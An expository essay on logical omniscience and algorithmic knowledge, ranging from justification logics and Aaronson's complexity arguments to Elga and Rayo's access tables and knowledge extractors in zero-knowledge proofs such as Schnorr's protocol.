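The library visitor is a harder case. If someone had asked her, she would probably have said within a second that the library was closed. She therefore knew it by the test of what she would answer, yet she walked there. Soysal proposes a more general test, which is whether the agent would behave in ways that tend to satisfy her desires if φ were true. By that test, the visitor apparently didn't know. A time limit doesn't settle which test to use, because it only restricts how long the algorithm runs after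 something has prompted it.

### Measuring proofs

Artemov and Kuznets (2009), in *Logical Omniscience as a Computational Complexity Problem*, test a whole system of logic rather than choosing a limit on the number of steps. They compare the length of each claim of the form "F is known" with the work required to prove F.

The basic test limits the length of proofs. A system passes if, for some fixed polynomial P, every valid claim A of the form "F is known" has a matching proof of F no longer than P(|A|), where |A| is the length of A. The strong test also requires an algorithm that finds the proof in polynomial time. A system that fails a test is logically omniscient by that test, because it contains short claims of knowledge with no feasible evidence behind them.

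The usual logics of knowledge fail both tests, given two widely held assumptions. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the class where a "yes" has a certificate that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. For example, a completed sudoku grid is easy to check, even though it may be hard to find out whether a large sudoku has a solution. coNP is the class where a "no" has such a certificate. Deciding whether a formula of propositional logic is a logical truth is in coNP, since a single assignment of truth values that makes the formula false proves that it is not. This problem is also as hard as any in coNP.

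In these logics, "F is known" is only one symbol longer than F, and it is valid exactly when F is. If the system passed the basic test, every logical truth would have a proof of polynomial length. These proofs would serve as certificates that a formula is a logical truth, so NP would equal coNP. If the system passed the strong test, one could also find the proofs in polynomial time, so P would equal NP. Most experts believe that both equations are false.

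*Justification logics* pass. They replace "F is known" with t:F, which means "t is a justification for F". If s justifies "if F then G" and t justifies F, then s·t justifies G:

s:(F → G) → (t:F → (s·t):G).

For the library visitor, s might be the sign with the opening hours and t her calendar. A claim that she knows the library is closed must then include the combined justification s·t. In the chain from p₀ to p₂₅, the justification for p₂₅ has the form s₂₅·(s₂₄·(… (s₁·t) …)), which contains the application sign 25 times, so a reader can see how many inferences the claim relies on. The claim must also list the logical axioms used in the justification, because otherwise a short name for an infinite list of axioms could hide an unlimited amount of information.

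According to Artemov and Kuznets, a justification is a "symbolic footprint" of the proof, which is why one can recover the proof quickly. But a system can pass the test and still credit the agent with just as much knowledge. In the justification logics they discuss, every theorem has some justification, though it may be extremely long, and a claim to know a remote consequence is itself long. The test therefore identifies logics in which the length of a knowledge claim doesn't reflect the reasoning required, but it can't settle whether an agent limited to 20 steps knows p₂₅. To determine that, one must still decide how long a justification the agent can handle.

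### Polynomial time and the next prime

Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, argues that the ordinary idea of knowledge in mathematics already depends on the difference between polynomial and exponential time. When he wrote the essay, the largest known prime was 2⁴³¹¹²⁶⁰⁹ − 1, a number with almost 13 million digits. Nobody would accept "the first prime larger than 2⁴³¹¹²⁶⁰⁹ − 1" as a new record, even though the expression picks out exactly one prime and testing the following numbers one by one is guaranteed to find it. The search must end because there is always a prime between a number and its double, which also sets a limit in advance on the number of steps.

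Aaronson attributes the difference to the algorithms available. Given the exponent k, a known algorithm writes out the digits of 2ᵏ − 1 in a number of steps proportional to how many digits there are. No known algorithm provably finds the next prime with similar efficiency, because nobody has proved that it is close enough for a search to reach it quickly. Even if the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture about primes, is true, the best known bound on the gap between primes still grows exponentially with the number of digits.

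Aaronson points out a strange consequence of this criterion. According to Cramér's conjecture, the gap between consecutive n-digit primes is never much more than n². If someone proved this, the search would provably take polynomial time, and the next prime would count as known. But for a number with 43 million binary digits, n² is nearly 2 × 10¹⁵, and testing even one candidate of that size takes substantial computation. Mathematicians would learn something about how primes are distributed without identifying the next one. Polynomial time therefore seems a better account of which types of question are manageable than of what anyone knows at a given moment.

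Aaronson defends polynomial time as a middle ground. The difference between n steps and 2n steps depends too much on technology and on details of the model, as does the budget of 20 steps. The distinction between finite and infinite computation is too coarse, because it ignores the difference between finding a solution and checking one. Also, if one polynomial-time algorithm calls another as a subroutine, the combination still runs in polynomial time. A budget of 20 steps lacks this property, since one 20-step calculation followed by another takes 40.

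Because of this stability, knowledge of *how* to compute things can satisfy something like the first premise of the collapse argument without making the agent omniscient. In 1965 Alan Cobham defined the efficiently computable functions by axioms that don't mention machines or running times. These functions include addition and multiplication, and if f and g are efficiently computable, then so is f(g(x)). One may also repeat a function many times, as long as its output is never longer than its input. Without that restriction, one could square a three-digit number 25 times, producing a number with up to about 100 million digits.

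Cobham's axioms generate exactly the functions computable in polynomial time. So an agent may know how to compute all of these functions and still be unable to compute others efficiently, such as perfect play in chess on an n × n board, which provably can't be computed in polynomial time. The equivalent of the second premise is false here, because trivial combinations of easy functions don't produce every function.

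Aaronson proposes asking which infinite families of questions an agent can answer quickly, rather than which single questions. For example, someone may know how to check that 43 × 37 = 1,591 without knowing how to find the factors of 1,591, because a fast method for multiplying is not a fast method for factoring.

One of three objections Aaronson discusses is that his proposal only moves the problem, since an agent that knows how to compute every function in some class apparently can't learn a new algorithm for one of them. He replies that the agent may have an ability without knowing it. He concedes that this reply requires an account of what agents know about algorithms, but argues that the proposal still explains why, if no fast factoring method exists, nobody knows the factors of certain large numbers.

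Another objection is that every question belongs to many families. "Is 432,150 composite?" belongs to the family "is this large number composite?", which people find hard, and to the family "is this large number ending in 0 composite?", which they find trivial. Aaronson suggests that the agent must know a fast algorithm for some family and also recognise that the question belongs to it. This seems right, but recognising the family is also a computation on a single question, and it takes a definite amount of time.

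The remaining objection is that the polynomial-time standard sets no limit on computation for a board of fixed size. Perfect play on the ordinary 8 × 8 board would take perhaps 10⁶⁰ steps, but that number is a constant, so by Cobham's axioms an agent who knows the rules also knows how to play perfectly. Aaronson answers that such enormous constants are rare enough that results about growth still explain most cases, and he doesn't claim to have solved the problem of omniscience. A chess player's ignorance has to be explained by the fact that 10⁶⁰ steps are far more than she can carry out, which again compares a definite number with the limits of a particular agent.

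## Using or recognising a fact without being able to state it

Under most accounts of algorithmic knowledge, the test of what an agent knows is how it answers when given a statement. But a strong chess player may pick the right move within seconds and still be unable to say what is wrong with the others. She would often answer "I don't know" to questions about the position, even though she plays as if she knew.

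What we say about her depends partly on what we take a belief to be. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), most philosophers of mind hold that believing something typically involves having a representation of it in the mind, which memory can store and recall. *Dispositionalists* think that belief is a matter of actual and potential behaviour, whatever is going on inside. *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* quotes the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who held that people show a belief in many different ways. Someone who believes that the ice is dangerously thin will say so and agree when others say so, but will also skate carefully.

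### Knowledge as a capacity

On Robert Stalnaker's account, quoted by Soysal, knowing whether φ is "the capacity to make one's actions depend on whether φ". An experienced outfielder runs to where the ball will come down, and would have run somewhere else if the batter had hit it differently. A fielder who always runs to the same spot will sometimes be in the right place, but he doesn't know where the ball will land, because his running doesn't depend on where it is going.

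Stalnaker says that an experienced outfielder knows exactly when and where the ball will come down for the purpose of catching it, but not for the purpose of answering the question "exactly when and where will it come down?" His other example is a "shrewd but inarticulate" chess player, who can use information about the position to choose a move but not to answer questions about it.

When such people succeed at something, that doesn't establish that they knew every fact that would explain their success. The psychologists Michael McBeath, Dennis Shaffer and Mary Kaiser proposed in 1995 that fielders run so as to make the ball appear to move in a straight line. A fielder who does this ends up under the ball without working out where it will land. His running at each moment depends on which way he needs to go, so he knows that direction, but he may not know the landing place until he gets there.

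The capacity account also has trouble with logical consequences. In another of Soysal's examples, Ola knows that her school has 6,299 students. She can order the right amount of school gear and answer questions about the number, but she has no idea whether it is prime, which it is. Stalnaker accepts that people can lack a capacity in this way because of their computational limits. But he also treats a proposition as the set of possible worlds where it is true. The number of students is prime in every world where the school has 6,299 students, so "there are 6,299 students" and "there are 6,299 students, and that number is prime" are the same proposition. If Ola believes it, she is disposed to act in ways that would suit her if it were true, and so in ways that would suit her if the number were prime. By Stalnaker's definition of belief, she therefore believes that the number is prime.

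Soysal avoids this result by adding impossible worlds. Stalnaker himself suggests that Ola's information can be available for one purpose and not for another.

### Information for one task and not another

Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, develop this suggestion, starting with the example of telephone books. In the early 1980s, computer hackers prized "reverse" phone books, which listed entries by number instead of by name. A reverse phone book contains the same listings as an ordinary one, but a reader can use it to find out at once who has the number 545-3899. With an ordinary phone book, that could mean reading hundreds of pages.

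Human memory works similarly. If someone asks Jack how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he immediately says that she's his neighbour in apartment 23-H. But if someone asks him who lives in 23-H, he can't remember her name, so he could deliver a letter addressed to her but couldn't greet her by name through her door.

Elga and Rayo's main example is a word puzzle, based on one with the word "deny" that Lawrence Powers published in 1978. The question is whether any English word ends in MT. Many people can't think of one, although they know the word "dreamt" and can spell it. If someone had told them beforehand that "dreamt" is an English word ending in MT, they might well have thought "I knew that already". But if they already had this information, it is unclear why they found the question hard.

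Elga and Rayo answer that the information was available for some tasks and not for others. They propose describing an agent's state of mind by an *access table*, which lists the information the agent can use immediately under each *elicitation condition*, such as being asked a certain kind of question. For someone who is still stuck on the puzzle, part of the table might look like this:

| Elicitation condition | Information available |
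|---|---|
| Asked to spell "dreamt" | "Dreamt" ends in MT |
| Asked whether "dreamt" is an English word ending in MT | It is |
| Asked for an English word ending in MT | None |

When she thinks of the answer, the last row changes. In Elga and Rayo's view, she need not have learned anything new, because the change makes information she already had available for another task.

Under the 1994 definition of algorithmic knowledge, the local algorithm only judges complete statements. Jack would presumably say yes to "Beatrice Ogden lives in 23-H", so he has algorithmic knowledge of it, even though he can't produce her name. The definition therefore counts some facts as known when the agent can only confirm them.

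An agent that can confirm an answer can sometimes find it by trying all the candidates. But someone who knows 30,000 words would need more than eight hours to check them all at one per second. Similarly, checking that 89 divides 8,633 is easier than finding a factor without help.

Some rows of an access table differ in the agent's task, not in the question. Elga and Rayo describe a patient, D.F., whose visual agnosia leaves her able to see but unable to report the shapes or orientations of things. When researchers showed her a slot, she was very poor at describing its angle or showing it with her hand, but she could post a card through it without error. The inarticulate chess player lacks only the words, whereas D.F. couldn't show the angle either, so the information was available to her only for posting the card.

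In other cases, what people say contradicts what they do. Competent cyclists typically begin a right turn by steering left, but most would say the opposite if asked to explain it. *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* points to elite athletes who make false statements about how to play their own sport. People generally say what they believe and act on what they believe, but these cases show that they don't always do both. Elga and Rayo suggest that this may be the difference between knowing *how* and knowing *that*, because the cyclist has the information available for turning but not for explaining. It is disputed whether knowing *how* is a kind of knowing *that*, but access tables can represent the difference on either view.

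### Does she know?

One objection to Elga and Rayo's table is that people want to know whether Jack knows his neighbour's name, and answering "for some tasks" seems to avoid the question.

Two rules would give a single answer about whether an agent knows something, but both have problems. Under the first, the agent knows it if the information is available for at least one task. David Lewis tentatively accepted a rule of this kind for knowledge. By that rule, someone stuck on the puzzle already knows that there is an English word ending in MT, because this follows from what she can use when spelling "dreamt". The second rule requires the information to be available for every task, but most people know the alphabet and still can't immediately say which letter is the seventeenth.

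Elga and Rayo reject the "at least one task" rule for belief and think that no simple rule will work. As a rough guide, they suggest that someone believes a thing if her access table predicts enough of the behaviour people ordinarily associate with that belief. This leaves what *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* calls "in-between" cases, where it is not quite right to say either that a person has the belief or that she lacks it.

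Elga and Rayo's best reply to the objection is an example in which any single answer about what a person believes leaves something out. A witness to a crime confidently picks thin, bearded men out of police line-ups, but with a sketch artist she just as confidently produces a picture of a fat man without a beard. A second witness does the reverse, picking beardless men and producing sketches of bearded ones. If we say the first witness believes the man had a beard, we will be wrong about her sketches, and if we say she is unsure, we will wrongly expect her to hesitate. Saying that she is confused or has contradictory beliefs doesn't distinguish her from the second witness, who behaves differently. To predict what either will do, we have to say which information each uses for which task.

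This seems a good enough reason to give up the single answer when different tasks give different results. In ordinary life the results mostly match, and then "she knows" is a convenient summary. When they differ, the person asking usually has a task in mind and can name it. An examiner who wants Jack to fill in the name of the person in 23-H can conclude that he doesn't know it for that purpose.

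A more serious worry is that an access table could become a mere list of what the agent does in each situation, with a separate row for every question. It would then explain as little as a list of known sentences that the modeller wrote by hand. Elga and Rayo reply that a good table's conditions should be fine enough to account for as much of the agent's rational behaviour as possible, but coarse enough to describe that behaviour systematically. For example, "given an apartment number, asked for a name" is a useful condition because it covers all of Jack's neighbours. They deliberately leave open what mechanism produces the behaviour.

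In *Logical omniscience*, Schwarz treats the mechanism that keeps people from using information they already have as the central problem. He gives the example of making a chess move without seeing that it allows checkmate in two. Someone could explain the danger to him one move at a time without telling him anything new, because he had all the information but had not put it together. In models that divide the mind into fragments, each with its own information, this is a failure to combine fragments. Schwarz calls this "a crude simplification", because people can often combine two or three such facts but not seven or eight. The information may also be in the wrong format, or in a part of memory that is hard to search.

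*Fragmentation and Representation Processing* likewise distinguishes dividing an agent's information into fragments from limits on how she processes representations. The chess example seems to need the second explanation, because the number of steps matters as well as the task. In *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, Rayo and Elga partly allow for such steps. They represent an agent's state of mind by several assignments of degrees of confidence, each tied to a choice she might face. As her attention shifts during a train of thought, further batches of "obvious" logical information become available to her. A competent agent who is not logically omniscient can therefore work towards a conclusion she could not have given at the start.

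### A sum nobody has asked about

On Soysal's view, Ola knew that 19,822 + 2 is 19,824 before anyone asked her. A critic could say that she did not know it yet and was only ready to find out.

Robert Audi drew the relevant distinction in *Dispositional Beliefs and Dispositions to Believe* (1994). A *dispositional belief* is one that a person already has, even when she isn't thinking about it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, Harry thinks that plaid ties are hideous, though the thought rarely occurs to him. A *disposition to believe* is a readiness to form a belief that one does not yet have. For example, a man with his back to a clock that shows twenty to four doesn't yet believe that it is twenty to four, but he will as soon as he turns round.

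The man with the clock shows that someone can be about to believe something without yet believing it. Ola was like him in that she had never stored the sum, but she needed only a moment's calculation, while he needed new information from the clock. If belief requires a stored representation of the fact itself, she already believed the rule that adding 2 to a number ending in 2 changes the last digit to 4, but had only a disposition to believe the sum. If believing something means being able to act on the information, she already believed the sum as well.

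There are 9,000 five-digit numbers ending in 2, so on Stalnaker's account Ola knows 9,000 sums of this kind. On the stored-representation view, she has one rule and 9,000 dispositions. Both views predict that she will answer correctly, but they explain her answers differently, which matters if something goes wrong. If she had learned the wrong rule, she would get all 9,000 sums wrong, whereas someone who had memorised the sums separately might get only one wrong. For predicting what she can do now, it doesn't matter whether she looks up the answer or computes it. Elga and Rayo quote Parikh's analogy of book buyers who care only that their books ship quickly, not whether the seller had them in a warehouse or printed them on demand.

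One could try to use Audi's distinction to avoid access tables. Jack would then form the belief that Beatrice Ogden lives in 23-H only when someone mentions her name. Elga and Rayo ask what in his earlier state of mind explains why he answered so easily. If nothing does, his memories are not part of his state of mind, which is hard to accept. If the explanation is a memory that had not yet become a belief, one still has to say which questions allow him to recall it, and this again makes his information relative to a task.

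Jack and Ola also show that storage is a poor guide to what someone can answer. Jack can't produce the name even though it is in his memory, and Ola can state the sum immediately without ever having stored it. A disposition to believe is also a poor guide unless one adds a time limit. A patient student is disposed to believe that 8,633 is composite, because she will find a factor if she keeps dividing. By the same standard, a mathematician may be disposed to believe a theorem that would take her ten years to prove.

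### Five cases

These examples suggest five ways a fact can be available to an agent whose information settles it. Which one applies depends on the question and how much time the agent has, so the same fact can be available in different ways for different tasks.

1. *Stated at once.* The agent gives the fact immediately in reply to an open question, whether by looking it up or by computing it. Ola says that 19,822 + 2 is 19,824. Someone who could state a fact but chooses to hide it also belongs here, because what she lacks is willingness.

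2. *Reached by the agent through intermediate steps.* The agent can't answer at once but gets there by steps that it chooses itself, without further information. A student divides 8,633 by one prime after another and finds at the 24th that it is composite. If a teacher had chosen the steps and the student had only agreed to each one, she would have recognised the steps without showing that she could find them.

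3. *Used in action but not stated.* What the agent does depends on the fact, but the agent can't state it. D.F. turns the card to match the slot as she posts it, and can't report the slot's angle.

4. *Recognised when offered but not produced.* The agent accepts the right answer and rejects wrong ones, but can't come up with the answer itself. Someone stuck on the word puzzle accepts "dreamt" and rejects "exempt", which ends in PT. Rejecting wrong answers is essential, since a person who says "I knew that already" to every suggestion has recognised nothing.

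5. *Recovered only by an outside procedure.* The agent can't state the fact, act on it or recognise it, but someone else can obtain it from the agent's state. An ordinary phone book is a simple model of this. It contains the name that goes with 545-3899, and a reader can find it by going through the listings. If she instead calls the number and asks who is speaking, she has not recovered the name from the book. It is harder to say what she has recovered if the procedure involves a lot of computation. Someone who finds "8,633" in another person's notebook and works out its factors has done the arithmetic herself. Without some limit on the procedure, every consequence of an agent's information would count as recoverable, and cryptographers impose such a limit by requiring the procedure to be efficient.

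## Knowledge as what can be extracted from a machine

If Alice logs in to a computer by sending her password, anyone listening on the line can use it later. In the 1980s, cryptographers invented protocols in which a program acting for Alice convinces the computer that it knows a secret, without revealing anything that would help someone else find it. To prove that such a protocol is secure, they had to define what it means for a program to know a secret that it never states. Roughly, they said that a program knows a secret if someone with enough access to the program could easily extract the secret from it.

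### Interactive proofs and zero knowledge

An *interactive proof* is an exchange of messages in which one machine, the *prover*, tries to convince another, the *verifier*, that a statement is true. *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1989) gave the prover unlimited computing power and the verifier only polynomial time, and let both toss coins in private. The verifier should accept a true statement with very high probability, and no prover should have more than a tiny chance of getting a false one accepted.

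One of their examples concerns squares. A number y is a square modulo x if some number's square leaves remainder y when divided by x. Among numbers that share no factor with 21, the squares modulo 21 are 1, 4 and 16, so 5 is not a square. If x is a long number with unknown factors, nobody has published a feasible method that always tells squares from non-squares.

To check the claim that 5 is not a square modulo 21, the verifier picks a random number z and tosses a coin. It sends the remainder of z² for heads and of 5z² for tails, so if z is 2, it sends 4 or 20. The prover has to say which way the coin fell. A prover that can recognise squares can do this easily, because z² is always a square and 5z² never is. If 5 were a square, both kinds of message would look the same, and the prover could only guess, with less than one chance in a million of being right 20 times in a row.

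The verifier already knows how its coins fell, so it learns nothing from the prover's answers except that the claim is true. Goldwasser and colleagues call a proof *zero-knowledge* if the verifier could have produced everything it sees, with the same or almost the same probabilities, in polynomial time without the prover. This must hold even for a verifier that doesn't follow the protocol. If x is long, a dishonest verifier could send 42 and learn from the reply whether 42 is a square modulo x, which it may be unable to compute itself. The simple protocol may therefore not be zero-knowledge.

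Goldwasser and colleagues give a more elaborate protocol that is zero-knowledge. Bellare and Goldreich explain in *On Defining Proofs of Knowledge* (1992) that the verifier first proves that it knows how it made the number it sent, so the prover answers only verifiers that already know the answer.

A textbook chapter, *Proofs and algorithms*, quotes Goldwasser's advice: "Let's not try to define knowledge, but try to define zero-knowledge." But the improved protocol relies on the verifier knowing something, so fully explaining why it works requires a definition of knowledge too. Implicit knowledge can't serve as that definition, because a verifier that has x already knows, implicitly, whether 42 is a square.

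### Getting a secret out of a program

*Zero Knowledge Proofs of Identity*, in which Feige, Fiat and Shamir proposed using such proofs for identification, calls the notion of knowledge "very fuzzy". Bellare and Goldreich's definition builds on theirs and on the original paper. A prover knows a solution to a problem if one could modify the prover so that it outputs the solution. To make this precise, they use a *knowledge extractor*, an efficient algorithm that can send messages to the prover and run it any number of times. The extractor is given the problem and the prover's replies, but not the prover's private data or coin tosses.

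A protocol that Claus Schnorr published in 1989 shows how an extractor works. In a version with small numbers, all multiplication is modulo 23. The powers of 2 are 2, 4, 8, 16, 9, 18, 13, 3, 6, 12 and 1, and then they repeat, so exponents can be reduced modulo 11. Alice's secret is the exponent 7. Her public value is 13, because 2⁷ = 128 leaves remainder 13 when divided by 23. With numbers of the size used in practice, nobody knows a feasible way to compute the exponent from the public value.

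Each run of the protocol has three messages:

1. Alice's program picks a random exponent r and sends the *commitment* 2ʳ.
2. The verifier sends a random *challenge* c between 0 and 10.
3. The program sends the *response* s = r + 7c, modulo 11.

The verifier accepts if 2ˢ equals the commitment times 13ᶜ. Suppose r is 4, so the commitment is 16. If the challenge is 3, the response is 4 + 21 = 25, which is 3 modulo 11. The verifier accepts because 2³ is 8 and 16 × 13³ also leaves remainder 8.

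The extractor now puts the program back into the state it was in just after sending 16, and sends the challenge 5 instead. The response is 4 + 35 = 39, which is 6 modulo 11. This also passes the check, since both sides come to 18. The random exponent was the same both times, so subtracting one response from the other removes it:

6 − 3 = secret × (5 − 3), modulo 11.

The secret is therefore 3 divided by 2, modulo 11. Dividing by 2 is the same as multiplying by 6, because 2 × 6 = 12, which leaves remainder 1 when divided by 11. Since 3 × 6 = 18, which leaves remainder 7, the secret is 7.

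The extractor works whether or not the program stores the number 7 or uses the formula for s. If both responses pass the check, then 2³ = 16 × 13³ and 2⁶ = 16 × 13⁵. Dividing the second equation by the first gives 2³ = 13², and 7 is the only secret exponent consistent with this. So anyone can easily compute the secret from any program that can answer two challenges after the same commitment.

Someone without the secret can prepare for one challenge. She guesses that it will be 3, picks a response, say 3, and calculates the commitment that would make the check succeed, which is 2³ divided by 13³, or 16. She passes if the challenge is 3 and otherwise has no response ready. The record of her successful run, (16, 3, 3), is identical to Alice's. Anyone can therefore produce such records with the right probabilities, and a verifier that follows the rules learns nothing from a run except that the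 prover passed.

### Provers that succeed only some of the time

A cheat who guesses the challenge succeeds once in 11 runs, so a single success is weak evidence of knowledge. Bellare and Goldreich allow for this with a *knowledge error* κ(x), which is roughly the probability that the verifier accepts a prover that does not know the solution to problem x. Let p(x) be the probability that a given prover convinces the verifier. The protocol is a *proof of knowledge* with error κ if some prover always succeeds and there are a single extractor and a constant c such that, for every prover with p(x) > κ(x), the extractor outputs a solution within an expected number of steps of at most

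|x|ᶜ / (p(x) − κ(x)),

where |x| is the length of x.

In the small version of Schnorr's protocol, κ is 1/11. A prover that could answer at most one challenge after each commitment would succeed, on average, at most once in 11 runs. A prover that does better must be able to answer at least two challenges after some commitments, and the extractor can look for one of those commitments. For a program that answers five of the 11 challenges each time, p − κ is 4/11, so the bound is 2.75 times |x|ᶜ. For a program that answers only two, it is 11 times |x|ᶜ. Running the protocol three times in a row reduces the error to about one in 1,331.

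Earlier definitions require extraction only from provers whose probability of success is at least 1/nᶜ for some fixed c, where n is the length of the problem. Suppose Bob succeeds with probability 1/n on some problems, 1/n² on others, 1/n³ on others, and so on. No fixed c covers all of these, so the earlier definitions don't require extraction from him, even though he succeeds too often to ignore. If Alice sends solutions only to people who have convinced her that they already know them, the earlier definitions aren't enough to prove that she gives nothing away to Bob. Bellare and Goldreich's definition is enough, because the extractor still succeeds and only takes longer when Bob convinces her less often.

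### Why the extractor may rewind

*Rewinding* a program means returning it to an earlier state and continuing differently. The computer that Alice logs in to can't do this. It sends one challenge, gets one response, and receives a new commitment the next time she logs in. If it could rewind her program, it could extract her secret.

The extractor needs some power that the verifier lacks. Otherwise, no protocol could prove knowledge of a secret while keeping it hidden. Bellare and Goldreich point out that if a proof of knowledge is zero-knowledge, the extractor can't find the solution from the record of a single successful conversation.

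Rewinding is legitimate because the extractor is used to establish what the prover can do and takes no part in the protocol. Just after sending 16, Alice's program could answer either the challenge 3 or the challenge 5, although it will face only one. Stalnaker ascribes this kind of capacity to an experienced outfielder. Bellare and Goldreich formally treat a prover as a function from the conversation so far to the probabilities of its next message, so rewinding means looking up the function's value for two different conversations.

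One can also physically rewind a program by copying its memory and running both copies. An attacker who did this just once to a device that holds a secret could break Schnorr's protocol. Canetti, Goldreich and colleagues (2000), in *Resettable Zero-Knowledge*, constructed protocols that stay zero-knowledge even if an attacker can repeatedly reset the prover and make it reuse the same random choices. Nobody can rewind Alice, so if she did the arithmetic in her head, a claim about her two responses would be about what she would have said.

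Some extractors don't need to rewind the prover. In *Communication-Efficient Non-interactive Proofs of Knowledge with Online Extractors*, Fischlin designed proofs from which an extractor gets the secret immediately. His analysis assumes that making or checking a proof requires querying a shared random function, and that the extractor has the advantage of seeing the prover's queries.

### Practical knowledge

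Logicians who study knowledge soon took an interest in these protocols. In *Relative Knowledge and Belief*, Fischer and Zuck (1987) pointed out a further problem with implicit knowledge. Implicit knowledge is knowledge that a statement is true, but a prover may need to know a value, such as a square root of y modulo n. Several values can be correct, and the prover needs only one. For example, the square roots of 4 modulo 21 are 2, 5, 16 and 19.

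Fischer and Zuck define knowledge relative to an efficient algorithm M, which takes the agent's local state and must always return either a correct value or "?". The agent knows the value relative to M if M doesn't return "?". Suppose the value sought is a square root of 1,367 modulo 8,633, and the prover has the number 100 in its private data. M squares 100, finds that 10,000 leaves a remainder of 1,367 when divided by 8,633, and returns 100. If the stored number had been 101, M would have returned "?". The prover may have no general method for finding square roots modulo 8,633, but it happens to have this root. Fischer and Zuck call this accidental knowledge, and think it may be the essence of what a prover knows.

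M resembles a sound local algorithm, but it has to produce an answer rather than check a proposed one. It could therefore represent Jack's inability to name his neighbour in 23-H, which the 1994 definition of algorithmic knowledge did not capture.

Halpern, Moses and Tuttle (1988), in *A Knowledge-Based Analysis of Zero Knowledge*, used a related notion, *practical knowledge*, which takes the agent's limited computing power into account. They defined interactive proofs in terms of it and showed that during a zero-knowledge proof, the verifier gains no practical knowledge of any fact except the one the prover is proving, and doesn't learn how to compute anything new, such as the factors of a number. The 1994 paper on algorithmic knowledge cites their work as a precursor.

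They left open whether any formula about knowledge is true exactly when a proof is zero-knowledge. Halpern, Pass and Raman (2009) found one in *An epistemic characterization of zero knowledge*. Roughly, it requires that if the verifier can produce a solution to some problem after the conversation, it could already have produced one before. A variant of the formula characterises proofs of knowledge.

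These logical definitions use an algorithm that works on the agent's own local state, whereas a knowledge extractor works from outside, so the two can give different results. If Alice's program can only respond to challenges, its local algorithm returns "?" when asked whether the secret is 7. The program therefore has no algorithmic knowledge of the answer, but an extractor can still get the number out of it. The program acts on the secret without being able to state it, as the patient D.F. did with the angle of the slot.

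### Who does the work?

An obvious objection to this definition is that the extractor might find the secret by itself. In the small version of Schnorr's protocol, it could try all 11 exponents without running Alice's program. Requiring the extractor to be efficient doesn't help if the problem can be solved in polynomial time, because the extractor can still ignore the prover and solve the problem. Even a verifier that accepts everyone would then satisfy the definition, and every prover would count as knowing the solution, including one that sends only blank messages.

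The definition can also let the extractor solve a hard problem without the prover's help. Bellare and Goldreich observe that if someone can find a solution in t steps from the problem alone, a knowledge error below 1/(2t) can be treated as zero. With zero error, the definition allows the extractor at least 1/p steps when the prover succeeds with probability p. If p is one in 10¹⁵ and a search takes 10¹² steps, the extractor has more than enough time to find the solution by searching. This is harmless in a security proof, where it matters only that the solution could be obtained in that many steps, but it would be odd to conclude that this prover knew the solution.

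Aaronson discusses a more extreme case, which philosophers including Hilary Putnam and John Searle have used to argue against the view that the mind is a computer. A waterfall turns each possible initial state into a different final state. Suppose someone labels many initial states with chess positions, and labels each resulting final state with a good move in that position. Under this labelling the waterfall plays good chess, and under another it would factor numbers. On this argument, what a physical system computes depends entirely on how an observer interprets it.

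Aaronson replies that anyone using the waterfall to choose a move would need an efficient way to turn a chess position into an initial state and to read a move off the final state. Writing down the labels in advance would require finding a good move for every position, and working them out as needed would require finding one for the current position. Either way, the person would find the move without the waterfall's help. Aaronson conjectures that for any chess program that uses a waterfall, there is an equally good one that doesn't and that needs similar time and memory. He has no proof, because a proof would require detailed knowledge of the waterfall's physics, but he thinks the conjecture is overwhelmingly likely to be true.

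One could object that Aaronson assumes the states are described in a "reasonable" way, which excludes descriptions that already contain good chess moves. He accepts this, but says every computational problem involves such an assumption. For example, factoring would be trivial if people always wrote whole numbers as products of primes.

Complexity theorists have a similar difficulty when they ask which problems in P are the hardest. They call a problem hardest if an algorithm that can consult a solver for it can solve every other problem in P. They usually restrict the algorithm, for example to a working memory of about log n bits for an input of length n, because an algorithm with polynomial time could ignore the solver and solve every problem alone, so every problem in P would count as hardest. Aaronson concludes that a claim that two computations are equivalent has content only if someone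 can translate between them using a method too weak to solve either problem. The same precaution would help with extraction, since an extractor that produces an answer it is too weak to find alone must have got it from the machine.

### The cost with the machine and without it

Aaronson's conjecture suggests a test of whether an answer comes from the machine or from the person reading it. The test compares how many steps it takes to get the answer by the fastest known method that uses the machine and by the fastest known method that doesn't. As in Bellare and Goldreich's work, each use of the machine counts as one step, however much computation the machine does.

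| Machine | Answer sought | Cost with the machine | Cost without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterfall | A good chess move | As much as finding the move | The same |
| Alice's program, modulo 23 | Her secret | Two responses and a division | At most 11 trials |
| Alice's program, with a 256-bit secret in a well-chosen system | Her secret | Two responses and a division | About 2¹²⁸ steps |
| Phone book | The name for 545-3899 | Reading up to hundreds of pages | Impossible by calculation alone |

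The test is clearest when the two amounts of work are the same or extremely different. The waterfall contributes nothing, and an eavesdropper's copy of an encrypted message doesn't reveal the content unless someone breaks the encryption. With a 256-bit secret, almost all the work of finding the secret must already have gone into Alice's program or into whatever supplied it. The small version of the protocol fails the test, even though the program and the extractor work in the same way, because 11 trials are about as easy as the extraction.

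Because each use of the machine counts as one step, the test also applies to machines with unlimited computing power. Bellare and Goldreich strongly disagree with some cryptographers who had claimed that it makes no sense to talk about the knowledge of such machines. They argue that an extractor may quickly obtain facts from one that nobody could work out alone in any reasonable time.

The comparison is less clear for a single question. If Alice's secret is 7, there is always a program that prints "7", and it finds the secret in one step without using her program. Bellare and Goldreich exclude this by requiring one extractor to work for every prover and every problem, so nobody can write a particular secret into it. For chess, one would have to compare the computation needed over many positions, which fits Aaronson's proposal to define knowledge by families of questions.

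A skilled reader can also supply the answer without meaning to. A grandmaster might get good moves out of a beginner by asking leading questions, and measuring the beginner's contribution would require seeing how well the grandmaster does alone. The same problem arises with probes, the small classifiers that researchers train to read information from a language model's activations.

The amount of computation needed without the machine also depends on what methods people have discovered so far. Nobody has proved that finding the exponent in Schnorr's protocol is hard. If someone published a fast method tomorrow, using the extractor would no longer save any computation, although Alice's program would be unchanged. It would be strange to say that the program had stopped knowing the secret. The comparison is better described as evidence about where an answer came from, and a new method can make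 that evidence worthless.

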